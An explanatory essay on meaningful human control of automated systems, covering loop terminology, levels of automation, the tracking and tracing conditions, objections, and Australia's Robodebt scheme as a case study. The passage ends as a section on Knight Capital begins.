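# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems, and why removing the human from the loop is treated as a safety hazard

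## What does it mean for a human to be in, on or out of the loop?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people stay able to understand, direct, stop and answer for what an automated system does. Arms-control negotiators use the phrase for weapons. Legislators and engineers have much the same aim for cars, medical software and credit decisions, but often call it human oversight, the legal and organisational term for assigning people to monitor a system and intervene in it. Nearly all of them describe the person as in, on or out of "the loop", a metaphor from engineering.

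The loop is a control loop, a cycle in which a system senses its environment, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result to inform its next decision. For example, when a bank customer sends money, the bank's software collects the amount, the receiving account, the device and the time. It computes a fraud score, compares it with a threshold, and releases or blocks the payment. Over the following weeks, customers report some of the released payments as fraudulent, and the bank's staff adjust the threshold or retrain the software in response.

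A human is in the loop when, for example, a bank's payments cannot leave without a clerk's approval. A human is on the loop when software approves the payments by itself while an analyst watches, and the money stays in the bank for ten minutes so that the analyst can still cancel. If the money leaves at once and the analyst reads the list of payments the next morning, the human is out of the loop, because the analyst may learn of a bad payment but cannot change it. The last two arrangements can have the same analyst and the same list, and differ only in the ten-minute delay.

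*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial picture with a test of what happens if the person does nothing. If the payment waits, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the payment goes through but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. A compulsory sign-off therefore counts as a gate, however routine it has become. An analyst who watches attentively and lets every payment through has made no causal difference to any of them, although the analyst would have vetoed a bad one.

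The test is useful because people mean different things by the same words. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that "human in the loop" has several origins. In aviation it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons it meant a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning it meant a person whose responses help to train the model. A bank whose staff label last month's payments as honest or fraudulent could truthfully claim a human in the loop in the machine-learning sense, even if none of those staff can stop a payment today.

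"Over the loop" is used even more loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, such as a manager who reads the bank's monthly fraud figures but is out of the loop for any single payment. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a guide from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), uses it for a supervisor who can take over when the system meets something unexpected, such as a driver using satellite navigation, who is on the loop.

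Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, doubt that the loop metaphor suits decision software. In a remotely operated robot, information travels from the sensors and instructions return to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. This path forms a loop, which a designer can extend to pass through a person. Software that makes decisions about people draws on data from many sources, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to return to each source. People can also confuse the metaphor with the everyday phrase "keeping a colleague in the loop", which means passing on news without expecting the colleague to act.

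The payment system partly supports this. Payments that the software releases produce feedback because victims of fraud complain. Refusals mostly do not, because the transfer never happened and the bank cannot tell whether it would have been honest unless the customer calls to protest. The bank, and anyone supervising the software from its records, can therefore see wrongly released payments far better than wrongly refused ones.

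### Automation by degree and by function

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. This definition doesn't specify how much of the job the machine has taken over. The best-known answer to that question comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and mechanical arms, and set out ten ways of dividing the work between operator and computer in a three-page table. Later authors usually condense the table, and the condensed version applies to the bank as follows.

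| Level | What happens to a payment |
|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk decides and acts with no help from the computer. |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options: release, refuse, delay, ask the customer for proof. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the clerk approves. |
| 6 | The computer carries it out unless the clerk vetoes it within a set time. |
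| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the clerk. |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the clerk only if asked. |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether the clerk hears of it. |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, and the clerk has no part. |

Up to level 5, the money stays where it is until the clerk acts, but at level 6 it leaves unless the clerk stops it. This is one step of ten on the scale, but Baum and Laux object that it is a change of kind, from gate to switch. They seem right, because a clerk who goes to lunch at level 5 causes a queue, while at level 6 the same absence lets every payment through. From level 7 upward, the clerk's position also depends on whether the bank can still call the money back, which the scale leaves out. A level 7 clerk who reads each notice promptly is on the loop if payments are held for ten minutes, but out of it if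 transfers are instant.

A single number also can't show that a designer has automated some parts of a job more than others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore applied levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The bank's software might gather the data and compute the score on its own, leave the decision to a clerk at level 4, and move the money automatically after the clerk chooses. The researchers took care over the choice of levels because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

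Suppose two banks both leave the decision to a clerk. At one, the clerk reads the customer's payment history. At the other, the clerk sees a fraud score of 87 out of 100 and two buttons. On the decision function both banks stand at the same level, but the second clerk has almost nothing to decide with, because the software has already done the analysis and shows only its result. An experiment from the year before the four-function model gives some support for keeping the functions apart. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people worked on a dynamic control task at various levels between fully manual and fully automatic, and the effects differed with the part of the task that the computer took over. (Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on.)

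### Five things that "control" can mean

A person who has "control" of the payment system may hold any of five powers.

A person can set limits on a payment system in advance, such as barring transfers above £10,000 or to accounts opened that week. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement and count it as a special form of being on the loop, although the person need not be watching when the system acts. The person judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, rather than whether each decision is acceptable. Baum and Laux add that the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. If nobody can revise the limits, they are only a design choice. Even well-chosen limits do not stop a mistaken payment that falls within them.

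Approving is the gate already described. Overriding means replacing or cancelling the system's output, for instance by recalling a payment during the ten-minute hold or releasing one that the software refused. Taking over means doing the task oneself. If the software fails and clerks have to judge payments by hand, they need the customer records, the skill and enough colleagues to keep up, so being able to override the software does not ensure that they can take over from it.

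Stopping a system is a cruder intervention than taking it over. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave SUPERMAN, an experimental robot arm of the late 1970s, a separate control for each. Pressing the STOP button froze all motion until the operator gave a further signal. Pulling on the control stick returned the arm to manual control, but this was difficult because the stick's position no longer matched the arm's. Stopping can also cause problems in systems with no moving parts. If a bank stops its payment software, for example, customers can be left unable to pay at supermarket tills. Whether stopping is safe depends on the fallback, which is what the system does to reach a safe state if no person takes over.

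A system can give a person one of these powers without the others. The clerk who approves payments one at a time may have no authority to shut the software down, while the engineer on call at night can shut it down but cannot release a payment. When transfers are instant and the bank cannot recall them, the only remaining controls may be limits and the stop switch, and the switch does not affect payments already sent.

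Baum and Laux show the same unevenness inside one car. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, because the car asks the driver to confirm each one. For routes, the driver is on the loop, because the car picks its own way around traffic but the driver can overrule it. In an emergency, the car brakes faster than anyone could react, though the driver might have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law. Asking whether the driver has control of the car therefore means asking several questions at once. Standards bodies use a similarly broad term, controllability, for the property of a system that lets a human or other outside agent intervene in its functioning.

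### Hazard, risk and safeguard

Safety engineers use the words "hazard", "risk" and "safeguard" more strictly than most people do. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Two hazards in the payment system are that the software can send a customer's savings to a thief and that it can refuse the transfer that pays somebody's rent. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safeguard is a measure that removes a hazard or lowers the risk from it.

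Suppose a bank's software handles 100,000 payments a day and wrongly releases one in a thousand, at an average loss of £500. That makes 100 bad payments and a loss of £50,000 a day. A clerk who approves everything leaves the loss unchanged, while one who catches 80 of the bad payments in time cuts it to £10,000. A third clerk who catches 80 but also blocks several hundred honest payments reduces one harm and adds to another. A person's value as a safeguard therefore depends on how many bad payments they stop and how many honest ones they block, which their job title doesn't show.

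Risk is also the usual basis for deciding how much human involvement to require. The PDPC sets the level by the severity and probability of harm, and accepts product recommendations made without a human, since a customer can ignore a bad suggestion. That reasoning would not cover a refused rent payment, which the customer cannot ignore. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar approach. In its checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for formal, fail-safe oversight where automated decisions are likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining the positions in one system. At the bank, that could mean a clerk who approves payments above a certain value or from vulnerable customers, an analyst who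 monitors the rest, and a manager who reviews the totals.

All of these arrangements can fail in two ways. First, no human may be able to intervene, because the system acts too fast, the organisation has assigned nobody to watch, or the person watching cannot change the outcome. Second, a human may be present but ineffective. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in a US review of research needs, already described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Having a person approve every case does not solve this second problem, since a reviewer facing a long queue tends to start approving cases without properly checking them. Overreliance, which means accepting or depending on a system's output more than its reliability warrants, also makes human oversight ineffective.

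Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop can protect people better than a clerk in the loop who clicks "approve" without judging. Wilson and colleagues fear that organisations will advertise the clerk anyway, a practice they name in their paper's title. An inspector can see from the bank's process diagram whether a human is missing, but to find out whether the clerk is ineffective, the inspector has to learn how often the clerk refuses a payment and how often those refusals are right.

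## What makes human control meaningful?

A clerk who approves every payment without reading it is in the loop but controls nothing. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the same worry about weapons. It first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law. A defence minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as only a small technical step, and one that could be entirely legal.

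Even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a weak sense, because somebody always sets some of the parameters of its mission. The group Article 36 argued that this alone was not sufficient and set three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 wanted this control over each individual attack. One attack may include several targets, but a weapon is no longer under meaningful control if it goes on to make several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

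Article 36 (2015) wrote in a briefing that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) uses an example from Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons. Someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person lacks the information to control the weapon meaningfully. They would lack time if they were shown a picture of the target for only half a second, and authority if they had a minute to look but were ordered never to refuse. In all three cases a human fires the weapon, but the shots fall much as they would if the bulb were wired to the trigger.

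Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, widened the list from the person to the machine and the organisation around it. They named four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
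- accountability to a certain standard.

Predictability depends partly on where people use the machine, so a weapon that behaves predictably at sea may not do so in a city. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and when a process runs too fast for people to react, Roff and Moyes allow another system to intervene. They also describe people exercising control before a conflict through design and training, during attacks, and afterwards by holding someone to account.

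Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started from how armed forces already use weapons. They reasoned that a definition of meaningful control doesn't help identify what is new about autonomy if weapons that have been uncontroversial for decades fail to meet it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, had asked in 2014 for commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody has had full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Their own proposal has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully;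 and designers, testers and trainers have done the work that makes control effective.

The proposals differ most over what positive action a person must take. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft when there may be too little time for a person to respond. People set the rules of engagement, switch the system on and watch it so they can switch it off, but nobody presses a button for each target. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. Article 36 was more cautious. It acknowledged the argument that such weapons are lawful because the operator understands the sensors and limits where and how long the weapons operate, but objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits must be.

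### Tracking and tracing

These lists name what a controller needs but don't explain why those things amount to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an explanation in the philosophy of free will, where people have debated for centuries what kind of control makes someone responsible for an action. Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires a power, unique to humans, to choose independently of ordinary causes such as genes and upbringing. On that view, handing a decision to a machine may seem to leave no one responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start instead from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as the actions come about in the right way.

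In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described a kind of control they called guidance control, which has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances a strong reason to act differently would lead to a different action. An agoraphobic who knows they ought to help someone in danger in the street but cannot leave the house does not meet this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, meaning that they see how their choices affect the world and accept that others may judge them for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the result, because they chose to rely on the coin. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons but does not meet the second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

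Fischer and Ravizza were mostly concerned with what goes on inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to a process made up of people and machines, such as the commander, planners, targeting software and missile that together lead to a strike. The whole system must then meet both conditions.

**Tracking** is the requirement that the system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts of its environment. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the fact been different. A thermometer tracks temperature in this sense, because the mercury would stand elsewhere if the room were colder. For a system that checks whether children are present at a target, the test has two halves:

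- if children were present, the system would register them;
- if no children were present, the system would not register any.

The system's behaviour must also change when the commander's moral reasons change, for example if the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives.

Tracking depends on how the system would behave in cases that have not happened, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that tells photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It relies on snow in the picture, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would therefore label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A bank's fraud software could have the same flaw if the thieves in its training data worked at night. It would catch thieves reliably until they changed their hours, and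 meanwhile it would block nurses paying bills after a late shift. Tracking does not require perfection, and probabilistic systems can qualify, but someone has to decide how responsive a system must be for its purpose.

**Tracing** requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person among those who design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and possible effects, and also that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases like that of the drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive.

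Responsibility for what a complex machine does can often be traced to several people. An airline pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let them act as they should in an emergency. The pilot cannot check everything, so the designers have a duty to make such checks possible, and if they neglect it, they may be responsible for an accident.

### A system that passes one condition and fails the other

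Suppose the bank from the previous section buys its fraud software from a supplier. The software stops transfers to thieves and lets rent payments through. Testers vary one thing at a time, such as sending the same sum at the same hour to a landlord and then to a known fraudster, and the fraud score changes as it should. When the bank decides that hospital bills must never be delayed and adjusts the settings, the software stops delaying them. For the payments it handles, the software tracks both the facts and the bank's reasons.

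The supplier's engineers know that they trained the software only on domestic payments and that its scores for foreign ones would be little better than guesses, but they consider every payment the bank's responsibility. The bank's head of fraud accepts responsibility for the payments but believes the software can judge any of them, and nothing the supplier has given her suggests otherwise. The system fails tracing because nobody both understands it and takes responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in a military setting, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave its use to commanders, who accept responsibility for that use but overestimate the weapon.

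As long as all payments are domestic, no customer notices anything wrong. The failure matters once the bank offers foreign transfers. The engineers would see the danger but would not think it was their job to prevent it, and the head of fraud would not see it. The bank could fix this without changing any code, by teaching her what the engineers know.

Neither condition requires a person at the controls. Once the head of fraud understands the software, it can run all night with nobody watching and still be under meaningful human control. If the bank instead leaves her ignorant and hires a clerk to approve each payment by its score, the system still fails the conditions, because the clerk understands it no better than she does. On this account, then, having a human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine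 Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, notes that only some of the many people involved need to meet the conditions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between two camps in the weapons debate. Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda argued in 2016 that no operator needs to be involved at that stage if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before releasing the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance. But they also agree with the critics that the machines of the time could not reliably tell civilians from combatants on a changing battlefield, so those machines failed the tracking condition.

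They also doubted that commanders would satisfy tracing just because a procedure told them to. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, had listed what a general would need to consider before using such a weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general who signs the order without understanding these matters is in much the same position as the bank's head of fraud.

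Designers can also improve tracking without making the machine more capable. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may stay under meaningful control if the road authority gives it a lane without cyclists.

### Four properties that engineers can design for

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates the two conditions into four properties of a system made up of people and AI. It applies them to two imagined cases. One is a car that can drive a whole trip by itself while the driver supervises. The other is hiring software that scores video interviews by candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice, and advances those who score above a threshold the employer sets.

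Car makers already specify an operational design domain, the conditions of road, weather and traffic in which the automation can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add an explicit *moral domain*, the conditions in which it ought to work. A hammer can serve as a weapon, for example, but that is not an acceptable use of it. For the hiring software, the designers would have to write down reasons such as reducing discrimination and letting candidates decide how to present themselves, and keep the software within limits that respect them. The researchers concede that moral limits are the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and nobody can fully quantify them. People may also decide that AI is unacceptable for the task, in which case the domain excludes the software altogether.

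The people and the AI need *compatible representations* of the task and of each other's abilities. If the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody steers. In hiring, the mismatch may be in a word like "teamwork", which can mean different things to the candidate, to the employer and in the data that trained the software.

*Matching ability, authority and responsibility.* Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. The rule amounts to an ordering:

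ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver alerted at the last second has full authority over the steering wheel but almost no ability to use it well. A manager who merely signs off on software's hiring recommendations has the final say on paper, but has not engaged with the assessment enough to use it. If the employer receives no explanation of the scores, as in this case, even an attentive manager has more authority than ability. The rule also guards against appointing someone without power just to take the blame.

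The fourth property is a link between the machine's actions and human decisions. Whoever makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator should also be able to work back from any outcome to the decisions that led to it, which requires records of decisions about design, policy and use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. At the bank, the tracing condition would be met if the head of fraud understood the software and accepted responsibility for it, even if nobody had recorded who set the threshold. Under the fourth property, the missing record is a defect because an outsider could not check the link.

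### Attempts to put the account into practice

Four years later there was still no agreed way of applying the idea. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviewed work in defence, automated driving and healthcare, and found that interpretations had become more numerous and more varied. Work on driving was the most advanced. Researchers there use a "proximity scale", which arranges people by how close their reasons lie to the machine's actions. The driver, who wants to overtake now, is proximal. Designers, regulators and society at large, who want roads to be safe, are distal. Calvert and others have also built a method for assessing tracing, which estimates how far each person connected with an automated car can exert meaningful control and combines the estimates into a score. Healthcare had no such frameworks, because a surgeon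 or physician is still plainly in charge of the machine. Calvert's framework extends the proximity idea to any autonomous system and aims to make designers consider everyone who influences the system, including the operator.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Suryana and colleagues, who applied the tracking and tracing criteria to interviews with 103 Tesla users. They found that there were gaps between what drivers expected of the car and what it did, and that drivers did not consistently follow the rules for supervising it. The method shows where control breaks down, but it does not set a threshold for whether a car passes or fails.

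*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. In traded control, the driver takes full control by turning the wheel, and the car takes it back when the driver stops steering. In haptic shared control, they steer together, both applying force to the same wheel. The study combines measurements of driving behaviour with questionnaires and drivers' own accounts. Using both kinds of data makes sense because people can feel in control when they aren't, so a driver's feeling of control is weak evidence on its own.

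### Objections

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". People also disagreed about what the human should control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but that others were dropping those words and could mean control over a weapon system or its critical functions. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says there is no consensus on the threshold for meaningful control. Governments have not agreed on the wording either, and American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

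Roff and Moyes answer that the term is deliberately open. They use "meaningful" chiefly to mark a concept that states still have to define together, and they regard where to draw the line as a political choice. That is a fair defence of a negotiating term, but it doesn't help an engineer. Tracking and tracing give engineers a better answer than critics of the slogan tend to acknowledge. A tester can show the classifier a husky in the snow, and an inspector can ask the head of fraud what data the software learned from. These tests can expose a failure, but they don't establish how much success is enough, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave to be settled for each use.

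It is also unclear whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, relevant and moral. They may be those of an operator, a designer or a legislature, and a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules society has made rather than its owner's private reading of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about which values the system should serve. The best defence of this position is that no definition of control could settle such disputes, and any that appeared to would rest on an unstated moral choice.

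Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, for military advantage. They judge that the attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon did what the commander wanted, and the commander understood it and is clearly culpable. They conclude that meaningful human control is necessary for acceptable behaviour but does not guarantee it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a rival reading, in which a system must track the reasons that people ought to act on, not just the reasons that move them. On that reading, the commander's deliberate war crime was not under meaningful human control. The original version seems more useful for assigning blame, since it holds the commander responsible for the crime, but the rival is closer to what most people would want from a safeguard.

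*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* adds that a system can track near-term reasons perfectly and still fail to track distant ones. For example, fraud software that applies an analyst's threshold exactly may still defeat the bank's larger purpose of letting honest customers pay.

A different complaint is that large organisations divide control among so many people that nobody really has it. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, draws on Merel Ekelhof's description of an ordinary air strike. On a cloudy night with heavy rain, a pilot flies towards a military compound carrying GPS-guided bombs. Other people have chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and selected the bombs. The onboard computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot authorises it without having seen the target. Umbrello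 concludes that the pilot's control is not meaningful, even though a person flies the aircraft and releases the weapon. He proposes looking for control at two levels, in the military organisation that plans the operation and in the design of the weapon.

Trabucco makes a similar argument using an imagined drone that requests permission to strike a vehicle before the vehicle enters a residential area. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, one second before its window for striking closes, and six noncombatants die. In her view, asking whether the operator had control overlooks the developers who made the drone and the planner who authorised its use there.

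Widening the search answers the complaint as far as tracking goes, since a system can respond to reasons that many people have fed into it. It helps less with tracing, because an organisation may have all the necessary knowledge and responsibility but divide them between different people, which is how the bank failed. Horowitz and Scharre accept that each person answers for their own part and relies on others for the rest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for at least one person who has both the understanding and the responsibility. Their standard is harder to meet, but it protects against the kind of failure seen in the foreign transfers.

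Trabucco also raises the objection that matters most to a safety engineer, that accountability should not count as part of control because it comes into play after an attack and does not affect how the machine behaves. Roff and Moyes would reply that people who expect to face consequences take more care beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise argue that tracing does more than identify someone to blame, because it ensures that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm. Both replies depend on a claim about how people behave, which needs evidence from real operators and managers rather than from philosophy.

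Missy Cummings, whose work Calvert discusses, takes the objection further. People make mistakes with automation, and some machines outperform them, so she would have regulators certify those machines for the tasks they do better. Calvert answers that certification is itself a form of human control, exercised at a distance by the certifier. This holds only if the certifier understands the machine and accepts responsibility for approving it. Even then, a system can be safe without meaningful human control or unsafe with it. The bank's software was outside such control the whole time, yet it harmed nobody while it handled only domestic payments. The commander's weapon was under control when it carried out an unlawful attack.

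## Why is removing the human treated as a hazard?

Strictly speaking, the absence of a human is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard. Safety engineers worry about removing someone like the bank's clerk because clerks often prevent harm in ways nobody has written down, so the organisation may lose a safeguard it didn't know it had.

Harm from an automated system usually develops in stages, and a person may be able to interrupt it at any of them.

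| Stage | At the bank | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An update to the software contains a mistake. | Review and test the update before installing it. |
| Wrong output | A thief's account gets a low fraud score. | Refuse the payment. |
| Action | The software releases the money. | Cancel the payment during the hold, or stop the system. |
| Harm | The thief has the savings. | Recover the money or compensate the customer. |
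| Repetition | The same mistake lets the next thief through. | Report the fault and get it repaired. |

Before removing a person, an engineer asks what else would interrupt the sequence at the same stage. If the bank caps the amount that can leave any account in a day, it can remove the clerk and still limit the damage from a wrong score. Without a cap or a hold, the clerk may be the only safeguard that can stop a wrong score from emptying an account.

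### What a person can add

People may recognise situations that a system's designers did not foresee. A customer who has just sold her house might send the whole sum, late on a Friday, to a solicitor she has never paid before. The amount, the hour and the unfamiliar account all raise the fraud score, so the system holds the payment. A clerk who knows how house sales work can ring her and release the money. The clerk needs to see more than the score to do this, and clerks misjudge unfamiliar cases too, but they can depart from the procedure.

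Machines also repeat an unreviewed error faster than people do. A clerk who spends three minutes on each payment and gets every one wrong makes 15 mistakes in 45 minutes. Software that handles 100,000 payments a day makes about 3,000 in the same time. Machine errors are also more concentrated, even when the average number is the same. If a hundred clerks each have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule, the bank should expect one of them to misread it. A single program with the same 1% chance will usually make no such mistakes, but one time in a hundred it will get every affected payment wrong. The bank could easily refund one clerk's errors, but perhaps not everybody's at once. Disagreement between clerks also reveals that something is wrong, a warning the bank loses when every copy of a program gives the same answer. On the other hand, the bank can fix a program everywhere at once, and a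 hundred clerks who learned from the same faulty manual will also make the same mistake.

Some harms cannot be undone. The bank can apologise for a delayed payment and release it, but it may never recover money that a thief has withdrawn. Protection against such harms depends entirely on safeguards that work before the action.

Without a responsible person, errors may go unreported and uncorrected. A clerk who keeps seeing honest customers blocked has a reason to tell someone, and so does a manager who must answer for the results. If nobody is in charge of the software, complaints go to a call centre whose staff can't see or change the score. When the same decision recurs thousands of times, holding someone to account for the early errors can prevent later ones. This partly answers Trabucco's objection that accountability comes too late to affect how a machine behaves, although it does come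 too late for the first victim.

### Robodebt

Australia bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. In 2015, its Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much. It compared the income they had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient didn't explain a difference, software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered, often a whole year.

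This produces false debts for people with irregular work. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The software would calculate that they had been overpaid in the months when they had no income and were entitled to help.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this happened. Its overview, reproduced in full in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes the checks that existed before the scheme. The department had used the same kind of data to choose about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to give more specific payment information. Averaging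 was rare and was often done with the recipient's agreement.

Under Robodebt, the department meant to "reduce (and preferably obviate)" its own staff's involvement, because the predicted savings depended on it. From September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year. The recipient now had to disprove the debt, so in Baum and Laux's terms the department had replaced a gate (the officer) with a switch (the recipient).

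Many recipients had no practical way to stop a debt. In the 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond. The department wrote to addresses that could be years out of date, and it left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Others confirmed the employer's annual figure online because it was correct, with no warning that the software would average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

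Officials could have intervened much earlier. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. According to an Attorney-General's Department summary, since released by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Department of Human Services' own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount its staff calculated by hand. The manual check therefore changed nearly every result, although the count includes small differences and doesn't show how much people were overcharged.

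People also reported the scheme's fault. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and then her directors that the process did not collect enough information to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, and the Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, after court challenges and advice from the Solicitor-General.

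The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Repayment could not undo the years people had spent under false debts. By July 2017, the responsible minister knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families had named the scheme as a factor.

Under Robodebt, having staff process cases did not protect people unless the staff also asked for evidence of what someone earned in each fortnight, which had been the old safeguard. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but averaging was widespread even when staff were involved. In 2015, while the department was still building the online platform, it ran a manual version of the scheme in which staff relied on the same tax data, and the use of averaging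 rose dramatically. In 2017 the minister put a manual step back before the averaging calculation, yet the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations over the next three financial years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed remedies that fit this reading. Its report, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the software as "extremely rigid" and called for design with human agency at its centre. The Commission asked for a clear way to seek review, business rules that independent experts can inspect, a body to audit automated decisions, and managers who respond to what frontline staff tell them. But none of its 57 recommendations requires an official to approve every automated decision.

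### Knight Capital

Robodebt ran for years because people with the power to stop it chose not to. Staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, wanted to stop its automated trading system but couldn't for 45 minutes. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the company. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

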